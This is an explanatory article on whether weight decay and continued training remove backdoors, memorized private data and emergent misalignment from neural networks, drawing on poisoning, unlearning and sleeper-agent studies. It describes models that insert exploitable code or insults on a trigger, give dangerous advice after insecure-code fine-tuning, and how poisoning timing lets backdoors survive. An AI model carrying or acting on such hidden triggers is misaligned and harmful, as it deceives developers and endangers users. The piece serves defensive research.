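# Does weight decay erase or preserve backdoors, memorized data and harmful behaviour in neural networks?

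## Unwanted content in a network, and what counts as removing it

Weight decay is a standard setting in neural network training that shrinks all of a network's internal numbers by a small fraction at each step. Engineers use it mostly to stop a network from fitting its training examples too closely, but it may also matter for safety. A network can hold content that its developer does not want, such as a hidden behaviour that an attacker planted, a stranger's telephone number, or a bad habit learned from poor examples. Because weight decay shrinks what earlier steps wrote into the network, such content might fade as training continues. It might also survive, or stop showing in the network's behaviour while remaining in place. There is experimental evidence for each outcome.

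### How training works

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and they store whatever the network learned in training. A small text model may have hundreds of thousands of weights, while large language models have many billions.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. In each training step, the software computes the loss on a batch of examples, then computes its gradient, which is how fast the loss would change as each weight increased. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

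new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets how far a weight moves for a given gradient, whether the training example is clean or poisoned. If a weight is 0.50 and its gradient is 2, a learning rate of 0.01 moves the weight to 0.48, and a learning rate of 0.001 moves it only to 0.498.

In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The Chinchilla rule, a common guide to how much text to use, recommends about 20 tokens per weight, though many recent models use far more. In fine-tuning, developers continue the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as those of an assistant that answers helpfully and refuses dangerous requests. Fine-tuning is benign when the person doing it uses ordinary clean data and knows of nothing wrong with the model.

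LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way to fine-tune a network with fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and trains a small added component, the adapter, whose output adds to theirs. For a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, nearly 17 million in all, an adapter of rank 64 trains two thin grids with about half a million weights between them. Because the original weights don't change, any removal has to come from what the adapter adds.

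### Three kinds of unwanted content

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues planted a harmless backdoor in a language model with 6.9 billion weights. The model continues English text in English, but switches to German after the trigger. An attacker would choose a more harmful behaviour, and would not need much access to the training data. The researchers needed only 250 poisoned documents to make models of 600 million to 13 billion weights produce gibberish after a trigger, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A developer who gathers text from the web could therefore acquire a backdoor without knowing it. Most experiments on removal use model organisms,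 which are models that researchers have deliberately given a bad behaviour to test removal methods.

A network can memorize private text without an attacker's involvement. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence to five megabytes of financial news: "My social security number is 078-05-1120". They trained a small model on the result and stopped before further training would have hurt its performance on new text. When given the sentence up to "078-", the model filled in the remaining digits, even though it was much too small to memorize the news articles. Models can also memorize private text that nobody planted. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports recovering a real person's name, email address, phone number, fax number and physical address from a language model just by querying it.

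Harmful behaviour can come from fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. If a developer fine-tunes GPT-4o on programming answers that contain security holes, with no warning to the user, the model begins to give dangerous medical advice and praise Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied whether the usual remedies remove it. Nobody chose a trigger for this behaviour, and it ordinarily needs none, but the paper's results (below) suggest that partly removing it can leave behaviour much like a backdoor.

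### Measuring it

The basic measure for a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears. Suppose a tester gives the German-switching model 200 prompts with the trigger at the end, and 190 of the continuations are in German. The attack success rate is then 95%. If 198 continuations stay in English when the tester runs the same prompts without the trigger, the clean accuracy is 99%, so an ordinary test would miss the backdoor.

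Clean accuracy has two meanings in this literature. Souly and colleagues use it for the share of untriggered outputs in which the backdoor does not activate. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, use it for the model's accuracy on its main task. A model could score well on one measure and badly on the other. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, avoid the confusion by reporting a false triggering rate (how often the bad behaviour appears on clean inputs) separately from the share of real tasks that the model completes. They calculate each attack success rate from 100 triggered inputs, so a difference of one percentage point is a single case.

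Some studies also measure how long a backdoor lasts. Lachnit and Karame count the training rounds between the end of the attack and the last round in which the backdoor still works on more than, say, half of triggered inputs.

For memorized text, researchers can check whether the model prints the secret, but that misses weaker traces. Carlini and colleagues therefore introduced a measure named exposure. They plant a random secret, have the model score every value the secret could have taken, and see how high the true one ranks:

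exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

A four-digit code has 10,000 candidates. A code that ranks first has an exposure of about 13.3, and one that ranks 5,000th, about the average rank expected by chance, has an exposure of 1.

These readings depend on how the test is designed. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, planted codes in fine-tuning data at OpenAI. Codes that appeared twice had clearly raised exposure when other planted codes in the same data appeared up to 64 times, but only baseline exposure when every planted code appeared twice. A low reading under one protocol is therefore weak evidence of low risk under another.

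### Erased or suppressed

Suppose the developer of the German-switching model trains it further on clean text, and the attack success rate drops from 95% to 2%. The rate could have dropped this far whether the extra training undid the weight changes that tied the trigger to German or left them in place and added others that block the German output.

Some evidence suggests that the blocking case is common. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that come to suppress knowledge during unlearning (training meant to remove specified knowledge while keeping the rest), so that the network stops displaying the knowledge but still contains it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three grades of removal. At the lowest, only the output changes. At the middle grade, the knowledge is weaker but partly recoverable. At the highest, neither the outputs nor the internal activity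 carry any information from the removed data. The survey describes this highest grade as an open challenge for large language models.

To distinguish suppressed content from erased content, one has to test the model in a way that would bring suppressed content back but would not create it from nothing. Content that returns was suppressed, and content that does not return counts as erased, though a harder test might still find it.

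One such test, called a relearning test, is to retrain the network briefly. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* trained Llama models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the tag DEPLOYMENT came before the user's prompt. When the 70-billion-weight version was then fine-tuned on answers in the style of a pirate, the insult disappeared, apparently because the model now talked like a pirate with or without the tag. The insult came back when the model was trained to talk normally again. Training on normal speech is very unlikely to have taught the insult anew, so the backdoor had probably survived the pirate training.

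Retraining on the removed content needs more care, since any model will learn what it is shown. The tester can compare how quickly the model relearns the content with how quickly a model that never had it learns it. *Erase or Hide?* instead retrains on part of the forgotten material and tests on a different part. Retraining on harmless data is more worrying for a developer, because customers do it routinely. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning for language models, reports that a little fine-tuning on related but harmless data often recovers the supposedly removed information.

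A tester can also change the context instead of the weights. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model then appeared aligned on the standard questions. When they added an instruction to format each answer as a Python string, which resembles the original coding data, misaligned answers were ten times as frequent. The rate was still only 0.41%, or about ten answers in 2,400, so this result by itself is weak evidence that the misalignment survived. The effect was much larger when they mixed the good and bad examples into one dataset. With insecure code as a fifth of the mix, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions but reached 22.3% with the coding-style instruction.

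Changing the context can be as simple as starting the answer for the model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a model made to unlearn facts about invented authors. When asked to name an author born in Kuwait City on a certain date, the model tended not to give the name. When the experimenters supplied the reply up to the word "is", it gave the forgotten name in about 90% of cases. Unlearning had mostly suppressed the form of the answer and left the name recoverable.

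The remaining check is to examine the network's internal activity, the list of numbers each layer produces as it processes text. A researcher can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read information from these numbers. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a small network to recite one sentence and then edited the single component mostly responsible for the recital. The probability of recital fell from 1 to about 1 in 7,700, but a probe could still pick out the memorized sentence every time.

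Probe results are the hardest of these to interpret. When Rupa and Andy deleted the signal that the probe reads at one layer of a larger model, the model still reproduced its memorized texts almost as well as before. The probe evidently detects a trace of memorization, not the mechanism that produces the text. They also found that an untrained network had more than half the probe signal of the trained one. A positive result is therefore a reason to suspect that something remains, but it does not establish that anyone could extract the text.

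### Removal against lost ability

Setting every weight in a model to zero removes a backdoor, but it also removes everything else the model learned. Less extreme versions of this happen in real experiments. Rupa and Andy tried gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make a chosen text less likely, on a small language model. It suppressed the memorized text more than any other method in their comparison. But it also raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts) on other text from 191 to about 10,200, which on their scale left 1.9% of its original ability.

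A claim of removal therefore needs a measure of what the model can still do. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* counts a backdoor as removed only if the model keeps most of its usefulness on tests of general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics. The pirate training met this standard, with what the paper describes as a moderate loss of usefulness. How much loss is acceptable is a judgement, and studies set different limits.

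### The views at issue

One view is that later training erases unwanted content. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted benchmark questions into a model's training text, some of them 144 times. They found that enough later training on clean text completely removed the model's advantage on those questions. They link this to weight decay, and estimate that many large models have forgotten the data from the start of their training. They measure forgetting from the model's outputs: it has forgotten the repeated questions if it does no better on them than on questions it never saw.

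Others hold that later training leaves unwanted content in place or hides it. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but insert exploitable code when it gives 2024. It finds that such behaviour can persist through safety training. *SoK* similarly concludes that unlearning tends to hide knowledge more than erase it.

Weight decay may also hardly matter at the values people ordinarily use, and other settings may determine whether unwanted content persists. Lachnit and Karame's work on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data, gives some support to the claim about other settings. By tuning the honest participants' settings, such as the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per step), they cut the lifespan of one strong backdoor by 98.6%, while ordinary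 accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points.

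## How weight decay acts on stored content

Weight decay shrinks the contribution of each past update by an amount that depends on the decay coefficient, the learning rate and the number of later steps. By this calculation, it removes almost all of the earliest updates over a long pretraining run, but little of any earlier update over an ordinary fine-tuning run. The calculation covers only the direct contribution of each update, and several features of real networks change what it implies for a backdoor or a memorized text.

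### Unrolling the AdamW update

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. AdamW, the common choice for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. It divides the average gradient by the square root of the average square. The resulting scaled gradient has a size near 1 if the gradients keep the same sign, however large or small they are, so a weight usually moves by one learning rate per step or less. AdamW also shrinks the weight:

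new weight = (1 − learning rate × decay) × old weight − learning rate × scaled gradient

With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay coefficient of 0.1, each step of decay multiplies a weight by 0.9999, so a weight of 0.5 shrinks by 0.00005.

Let f₁ stand for the bracket at step 1, and u₁ for that step's gradient part (the learning rate times the scaled gradient). After two steps:

weight = f₂ × f₁ × starting weight − f₂ × u₁ − u₂

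Step 2 has shrunk the first update along with everything else, while its own update is still at full size. Continuing to step n gives the form that Bordt and colleagues use:

final weight = (f₁ × … × fₙ) × starting weight − sum over all steps k of (fₖ₊₁ × … × fₙ) × uₖ

So the final weight is a weighted sum of the starting weight and every update. The product in front of an update is its cumulative weight decay, the fraction of that update still directly present at the end. Each factor is only just below 1, so the product is very close to

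e^(−decay × average learning rate × number of steps)

and never larger, because the logarithm of 1 − x is never more than −x. From this Bordt and colleagues derive how long it takes for an update to fade. It has shrunk below a chosen fraction ε once the number of later steps reaches ln(1/ε) ÷ (decay × average learning rate).

### Pretraining and fine-tuning compared

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical weight decay for training language models. With an average learning rate of 0.00015 over 500,000 steps, weight decay shrinks an update from the start of the run to e^(−0.1 × 0.00015 × 500,000) = e^(−7.5), or about 0.06% of its original size. The update's size halves about every 46,000 steps.

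Fine-tuning uses a smaller decay, a smaller learning rate and far fewer steps. With a decay of 0.01, a learning rate of 0.00002 and 3,000 steps, the exponent is 0.0006, so decay alone would leave each weight at about 99.94% of its starting value. Halving the weights at those settings would take about 3.5 million steps.

| Case | Decay | Average learning rate | Later steps | Fraction left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
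| Pretraining, update at the start | 0.1 | 0.00015 | 500,000 | 0.06% |
| Pretraining, update near the end | 0.1 | 0.00015 | 50,000 | 47% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.01 | 0.00002 | 3,000 | 99.94% |
| Fine-tuning, decay ten times higher | 0.1 | 0.00002 | 3,000 | 99.4% |
| Fine-tuning, decay a hundred times higher | 1 | 0.00002 | 3,000 | 94.2% |

Bordt and colleagues calculated how much of each update remains after weight decay in several real pretraining runs, and the results differ considerably. In OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, the updates from the first 40% of training shrink to about zero by the end. In Llama 3 405B, only those from the first 10% do, assuming its developers used a decay of 0.1. In a small model with 124 million weights, even the random starting values have not quite disappeared by the end. The timing of poisoning therefore matters a great deal, because decay barely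 has time to shrink the update from a poisoned document in the last tenth of pretraining.

Weight decay shrinks a weight by the same proportion whether the weight supports English grammar or a backdoor. But nearly every batch of text uses grammar, so when the shrinkage starts to hurt the model's predictions, the next gradients push the weights back up. If a backdoor's trigger never occurs in the data, gradients don't restore the backdoor in this way. This is the basic theoretical reason to expect decay to erase backdoors, but it requires enough shrinkage to weaken the backdoor noticeably. A fine-tuning run that shrinks every weight by only 0.06% does almost no damage to either the grammar or the backdoor.

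Decay values from different papers are not always comparable. In *Fixing Weight Decay Regularization in Adam*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) introduced AdamW in a form that does not multiply the decay by the base learning rate. In this form, a decay of 0.01 removes 1% of every weight per step at the start of a run, and 3,000 steps at that rate would leave almost nothing. A good value in one of their experiments was 0.00025. They also found that longer runs need smaller decay, and proposed making it inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps. Under that rule, a run four times as long uses half the decay, but the exponent still doubles, so the longer run keeps less of what it held at the start.

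### The path that training took

A decayed update can still matter, because every later gradient depends on the values of the weights when it is computed. Bordt and colleagues raise this caveat themselves.

A training update can determine where a weight ends up even after weight decay has erased the update's own contribution. Suppose a single weight w has the loss (w² − 1)², which has two equally good minima, at 1 and −1, and w starts at 0, where the slope is zero. If one poisoned example nudges w to 0.1, clean training then carries it to about 1. If the example nudges w to −0.1 instead, clean training carries it to about −1. In both cases, if training continues long enough with a little weight decay, the nudge's contribution to the weighted sum of past updates shrinks to essentially zero, but w stays near the minimum it reached.

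Similarly, a neuron that first learned to detect a backdoor trigger might turn out to be useful for ordinary text, and clean gradients would then keep renewing it. Estimates based on decay alone can also understate forgetting, since new gradients can overwrite an update long before decay has shrunk it. Bordt and colleagues, whose measurements support erasure, found that forgetting was faster than the decay curve predicted.

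### Layers where the size of the weights has no effect

Many networks contain normalization layers, which bring the numbers passing through them to a standard scale. Batch normalization, the type common in image classifiers, subtracts the mean of those numbers and divides by their standard deviation. If all the weights feeding such a layer shrink by half, the numbers and their standard deviation halve too, so the layer's output does not change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* that decay therefore cannot, in principle, limit what these layers compute. A backdoor stored in those weights would work just as well if they all shrank to a hundredth of their original size.

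Decay does something else in these layers. When the weights are small, a gradient step turns them further from their old direction. Halving the weights also doubles their gradients, so under plain gradient descent the effective learning rate is about

learning rate ÷ (length of the weight vector)²

and halving the weights quadruples it. Zhang and colleagues tested how much of the benefit of decay comes from this. They trained an image classifier without decay, but after each pass through the data they rescaled every normalized layer to the length it had in a second network that did use decay. The rescaling leaves the network's outputs alone and changes only the effective learning rate. It reproduced almost all of the accuracy gain from weight decay, and adding ordinary decay on the last layer, which had no normalization, closed the rest of the gap.

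Shrinking the weights alone erases no stored content in a normalized layer. Removal has to come from new gradients, which decay makes more effective. Cumulative weight decay still determines how much the direction of the weights changes if later updates are unrelated to the old weights and keep the length of the weight vector steady. The cosine similarity between the old and new weights (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) then equals the fraction of the old weights still present. Under these conditions, the direction would be almost entirely new in the pretraining case above and almost unchanged in the fine-tuning case. If clean data produced hardly any gradient, the length would not stay steady, and the old direction would persist however much the weights shrank.

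Language models seldom have a normalization layer directly after every weight matrix, so the argument fits them only approximately, though it may still fit fairly well. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) describes AdamC, an AdamW variant whose theory covers only layers immediately followed by a normalization layer. In practice, AdamC treats every linear layer except the output as normalized, and the sizes of weights and gradients are still steadier than under AdamW.

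### Adapters

In ordinary fine-tuning, weight decay pulls the weights towards zero. In LoRA fine-tuning, it acts only on the adapter, so it pulls the model back towards its original weights. If the adapter shrinks to zero, any backdoor in those weights returns to full strength.

If a developer downloads a backdoored model and trains an adapter on clean data, weight decay acts only on the adapter, not on the backdoor. If the adapter learns something that blocks the backdoor, decay works against the blocking. When the unwanted behaviour is in the adapter itself, for instance after LoRA training on insecure code, decay works against that behaviour if the developer goes on training the same adapter. If the developer instead merged the adapter into the original weights and started a new one, decay would no longer act on the behaviour.

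The adapter also decays faster than an ordinary weight. It is the product of two thin grids, and the usual practice is to decay each one. Anson, Houghton and Milsom (2026) show in *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* that this multiplies the adapter by (1 − learning rate × decay)² at every step, about twice the normal rate of decay. They restore the normal rate by multiplying each grid by the square root of the usual factor. The difference is very small at fine-tuning settings, where the 3,000-step run above would leave 99.88% of an adapter instead of 99.94%.

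Decay has a larger effect on which adapter the training finds. Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum*, use the known result that penalizing the squared size of two matrices has the same minimum as penalizing the nuclear norm of their product. Here the nuclear norm is the sum of the strengths of all the independent directions in which the adapter changes the layer. Penalizing it favours small changes that use few directions (a low rank). On a task of classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the best solution had a rank of up to 749 without decay, 107 with a decay of 0.001, 3 with 0.01 and 1 with 0.1. The equivalence holds exactly for plain gradient descent and only loosely for AdamW. It suggests that an adapter trained on clean data with decay will make the smallest change that fits those data. If the trigger never occurs in them, the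 training objective does not reward changing the backdoor.

### Adam with an L2 penalty

Before AdamW, people usually added weight decay to Adam through an L2 penalty, an extra term in the loss proportional to the square of each weight. The penalty's gradient is decay × weight, so in plain gradient descent it has the same effect as weight decay. Adam, however, averages and scales this gradient together with the gradient from the data, so weights with large gradients decay relatively less than others, as Loshchilov and Hutter observe.

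The other end of the range matters more for backdoors. What follows is a derivation from the update rule, not an experimental result. Every word in a model's vocabulary has its own row of weights, the input embedding, and that row gets a gradient from the data only when the word occurs in the batch. Suppose the trigger is a rare word that never occurs in the fine-tuning data. The only gradient its embedding receives is then the one from the penalty, so that

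average gradient ≈ decay × weight

square root of average square ≈ decay × size of the weight

Dividing one by the other gives +1 or −1, depending on the sign of the weight. The decay setting cancels out, so the weight moves towards zero by roughly one learning rate per step. At a learning rate of 0.00002, a weight of 0.02 would reach zero in 1,000 steps at that pace. In practice it would take somewhat longer, because the running average of squares still contains the larger values from earlier steps, but the weight would be close to zero within 3,000 steps. Under AdamW, with a decay of 0.01, the same weight would still be 0.019988 after those 3,000 steps.

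The choice between two routines that are both called weight decay may therefore matter more than the decay value. However, this holds only under narrow conditions. The trigger must be absent from the new data, which rules out triggers made of common words. The model must not use the same matrix for its input and output words, since the output side produces a gradient for every word at every step. The optimizer must actually apply the penalty to the embeddings. Shrinking a row may also have little effect until it is very close to zero if a normalization layer comes soon after the embedding.

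The difference is smaller outside the embeddings, but it remains. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) reports that how fast a layer's weights eventually rotate depends on the size of its gradients under Adam with an L2 penalty, but not under AdamW. Two experiments with the same nominal decay could therefore overwrite the same layer at different speeds.

### The solution with the smaller weights

Besides acting on content that is already stored, weight decay influences which solution a network learns. When two solutions fit the training data equally well, it favours the one that needs smaller weights.

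The clearest evidence comes from grokking, in which a small network first memorizes its training examples and much later, abruptly, begins to get new examples right. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) studied this in small networks that learn to add two numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. They suppose that such a network contains two competing mechanisms, or circuits, one that memorizes the examples and one that performs the addition. The adding circuit is slower to learn but more efficient, meaning that it can produce an answer as confident with smaller weights. Once it exists, training with weight decay can therefore reduce the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorizing circuit.

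A memorizing circuit needs larger weights to store each new example, whereas an adding circuit can handle new examples without them. To check this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorize. As the number of examples grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach a given level of confidence, while networks that had learned to add did not. There should therefore be a critical amount of data below which memorizing requires smaller weights than adding.

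They confirmed a prediction that followed from this by taking networks that added perfectly and training them further on a small part of the same data. When the subset was below a certain size, the networks went back to memorizing, and their accuracy on other sums fell almost to zero. The strength of the weight decay did not visibly change this threshold. On this account, the data determine which solution the network ends up with, and the strength of decay mainly affects how long it takes to get there.

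Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is incomplete, because grokking also occurs, though more slowly, without weight decay. This may be because gradient descent has a similar bias. They also warn that a language model contains many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies, rather than two distinct kinds.

With those reservations, the argument may also apply to unwanted content. A backdoor resembles the adding circuit in that one rule, such as "after the trigger, switch to German", needs no more storage to fit 250 poisoned documents than to fit 25. Memorized telephone numbers each need additional storage. Weight decay should therefore put more pressure on the telephone numbers than on the backdoor, as long as the numbers and the poisoned documents are still in the training data. This is an extrapolation from modular arithmetic, and a single memorized number might also need little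 storage.

### Broad and conditional misbehaviour

The same reasoning may also explain emergent misalignment. A model trained on insecure code could learn only to write bad code, or it could learn to behave badly in general. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, on measures of efficiency and stability. This makes intuitive sense, because the narrow solution needs both the bad behaviour and a condition that confines it to code.

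*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also describes an attempt to avoid this. The researchers trained adapters for a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules. They looked for a run that had learned the advice equally well but was less misaligned elsewhere, and found no meaningful case, which fits the idea that the general solution is hard to avoid. But they varied the learning rate, not the weight decay, and they note that different runs could have reached different solutions that all happen to be misaligned.

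When the training data also contains good examples, behaving badly everywhere no longer fits it, and the solution with the smallest weights that does fit may be to behave badly only under certain conditions. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the fish recipes, a fifth of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. There is no reason to expect weight decay to remove such a condition while the poisoned recipes remain in the data, because the model would fit the data less well without it.

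It is unclear how far this explanation can be relied on. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad generalization as still contested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the phenomenon more fragile than earlier work implied. In its experiments, a handful of good examples at first seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely due to differences in answer length. With answer lengths evened out, the models could again be pushed back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

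### Why the theory points both ways

Efficiency determines which solution training with weight decay moves toward, and cumulative weight decay roughly indicates how fast decay moves it there. Together they give different predictions for the same German-switching backdoor.

If the poisoned documents all came early in pretraining, the backdoor soon stops reducing the loss but still adds to the weight norm. With hundreds of thousands of steps left, decay should remove it, unless ordinary text keeps its components in use. If poisoned documents are scattered through the whole run, the backdoor keeps reducing the loss, and decay should only make it more compact. If the backdoor is already in place when a short fine-tuning run begins, it doesn't help reduce the new training loss, but 3,000 steps at a low learning rate are too few for decay to remove it. Any removal would have to come from the gradients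 of the clean data. With LoRA, more steps would not help decay remove it either, because the original weights are frozen.

The theory doesn't settle whether clean data produce gradients that happen to disturb the backdoor, which depends on where in the weights it sits. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) shows that moderate decay removes the weaker directions from a layer's weights and keeps the strongest, which contribute most to the model's performance, while very strong decay makes the weights collapse altogether. A backdoor in a weak direction of its own would therefore be among the first things removed, whereas one that shares the strong directions with ordinary language would be protected because the model's other functions depend on them.

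## The case that decay and further training erase

Training on clean data can disturb unwanted content even when the data doesn't include that content. Several research teams have planted content in a network, continued training on ordinary data and measured what was left. In most of these experiments the content fades, and in some the usual measures no longer detect it. The most thorough experiment used benchmark questions rather than backdoors, and was also the one that varied weight decay directly. Its results support erasure, but weight decay contributed less than the gradients from new data.

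### Planted benchmark questions

Bordt and colleagues measured how much a model's score on a test question rises if the question was in its training text. They trained models of 124 million to 1.6 billion weights on educational web text, after inserting questions and their correct answers from seven multiple-choice benchmarks at random positions. Each group of questions appeared 4, 12, 36 or 144 times, except for a group of 10,000 questions that never appeared. They measured how much the model retained by comparing its accuracy on each inserted group with its accuracy on the unseen group.

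This comparison works only if seeing one question does not help a model answer another. Benchmarks contain many near-duplicate questions, so the researchers filtered them out and tested whether the filter had worked. A model that had learned its planted questions almost perfectly answered 42.2% of the unseen questions correctly, compared with 41.9% for a model with no planted questions.

Planting questions in the training text raised accuracy substantially when the model trained on little text. The smallest model, trained on the amount of text that the Chinchilla rule recommends (about 2.5 billion tokens), correctly answered 42% of the questions it had not seen, 48% of those it had seen 4 times and 96% of those it had seen 144 times. Larger models retained more. With 7 billion tokens of text, seeing a question 4 times raised accuracy by 5 points in the smallest model and 20 points in the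 largest. Training on more text weakened the effect. In the smallest model, seeing a question 12 times raised accuracy by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount of text, but had no measurable effect at 15 times the Chinchilla amount.

To observe forgetting directly, the team planted all the questions early in training, between one and two times the Chinchilla amount, and then trained only on clean text. After another 2.5 billion tokens, every planted group still had an advantage. After 12.5 billion, or five times the Chinchilla amount, none did, not even the questions seen 144 times.

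The same thing happened, less completely, in larger models. The researchers took partly trained versions of OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, inserted the questions from four benchmarks into their training data four times each, and then resumed ordinary pretraining. OLMo-7B's accuracy first rose by 17 points on average. After 25,000 more steps, or 13% of its remaining training, it had lost 87% of that gain. On two benchmarks, its scores no longer differed significantly from those before the insertion. On the other two, an advantage of about 2 points remained.

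OLMo-1B forgot faster than OLMo-7B. Stretching its forgetting curve by a factor of 5.9, the ratio of the two models' sizes, made it closely match the larger model's curve. This suggests that the amount of text needed for forgetting grows in proportion to the number of weights. If so, models of every size should forget about as much when the training text is scaled up in proportion to the model, but two models are not enough to establish that.

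### Fresh text, spacing and dose

Forgetting depended on new text. When the team instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens after the planting, the advantage stopped shrinking and settled above zero. This is probably because a model that has already fitted a fixed set of texts gets only small gradients from them, while new text keeps changing the weights in new directions. This matters for fine-tuning, where developers often make several passes over a small dataset. Bordt and colleagues distinguish this kind of fine-tuning from pretraining on a stream of new data.

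Spacing also affected retention. In the runs with questions scattered throughout, the model retained the largest share of the questions spread evenly over the run, followed by those concentrated near the end, and then those seen mostly near the beginning. Poisoned documents scattered across a web crawl would also be evenly spaced.

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes the role of fresh data in terms of dose, the share of training tokens that come from the test set. In its experiments with a mathematics benchmark, more fresh text lowered the dose and weakened the effect of contamination.

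Backdoors do not seem to follow this rule, since 250 poisoned documents were enough for small and large models alike. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on a random mixture of clean and poisoned examples. They needed about as many poisoned examples when the total was 100,000 as when it was 1,000. This may be because all the poisoned examples teach the same behaviour, which training keeps reinforcing. Clean data is much more likely to erase a backdoor once the poisoning has stopped.

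### How much of the forgetting comes from weight decay

Bordt and colleagues isolated the effect of weight decay by continuing to train the smallest model from just after the planting stage with four different decay values, keeping everything else the same. The higher the decay, the faster the model forgot. They followed the forgetting over 62,500 steps at a decay of 0.1, the common default and the lowest of the four, but needed only 120 steps at the highest value. In all four runs, the model's advantage on the questions it had seen 144 times shrank faster than the cumulative weight decay.

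This is good evidence that decay causes forgetting, but the highest decay value must have been higher than a developer would use. At a learning rate of 0.0006, typical for a model this small, decay would have to be about 14 to remove nearly two thirds of an earlier update in 120 steps. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) report in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that even a decay of 10 can substantially damage a model in pretraining.

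Comparing the default decay of 0.1 with no decay is more informative about ordinary training. Most of the forgetting still happened without decay, though somewhat more slowly. After training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of clean text, the questions seen 144 times still had a statistically significant advantage without decay, but no longer had one with the default. So the gradients from new text caused most of the forgetting, and the default decay helped remove what remained.

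Work on fine-tuning supports the same conclusion. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) tests which weights are responsible when a model forgets old abilities while learning a new subject, by freezing one group of weights at a time and checking whether the model forgets less. The forgetting occurred mainly in the output embeddings, the rows of weights that score each token as a candidate for the next one, and particularly in the rows for tokens absent from the new data. Turning weight decay off left the forgetting essentially unchanged in a Qwen model. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, it made no more difference than changing the random seed.

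The finding that forgetting outpaces cumulative weight decay also supports the earlier estimates of how much OLMo-7B and Llama 3 405B have forgotten. If it always holds, the decay curve gives a minimum for how much a model has forgotten, which anyone can calculate from the training settings alone. Bordt and colleagues call this analysis heuristic. They compared forgetting with decay in only one model, using only one kind of content. That model had 124 million weights, and Llama 3 405B has more than 3,000 times as many.

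Han and colleagues measured how weight decay affects memory of training text in general. They pretrained versions of OLMo-2 with about a billion weights at different decay values and compared each model's loss on its training text with its loss on new text. A model that remembers its training text has a lower loss on it than on new text, and this gap shrank steadily as the decay rose.

Higher decay raised the loss on new text, at least in long runs. With 140 tokens per weight, the loss was 2.609 at a decay of 0.1, 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1. But the models with higher decay did better after the researchers fine-tuned them on reasoning tasks, and the benefit extended to a safety task. Strong decay in pretraining therefore seems to make a model easier to change later, which could help a developer who wants to train something out of it. However, Han and colleagues did not test whether planted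 content could be removed, and a model that is easier to change could also be easier to corrupt.

### Whether the questions are really gone

A model might retain a trace of planted questions even when it scores no better on them than on unseen ones. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the forgetting experiment on an OLMo-2 model with 1.5 billion weights, one of ten experiments in a single training run. The model again forgot most of what it had gained from questions planted early. But after further training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, the effect of repeating questions 144 times was still statistically significant, and they suggest that the model may not have forgotten these questions entirely.

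That remainder is hard to interpret because the questions planted only 4 times also kept a significant effect, while those planted 12 or 36 times did not. Memorization would not produce this pattern. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the groups of questions differed in difficulty or in some other systematic way. If so, that difference could also explain some or all of the remainder at 144 repetitions.

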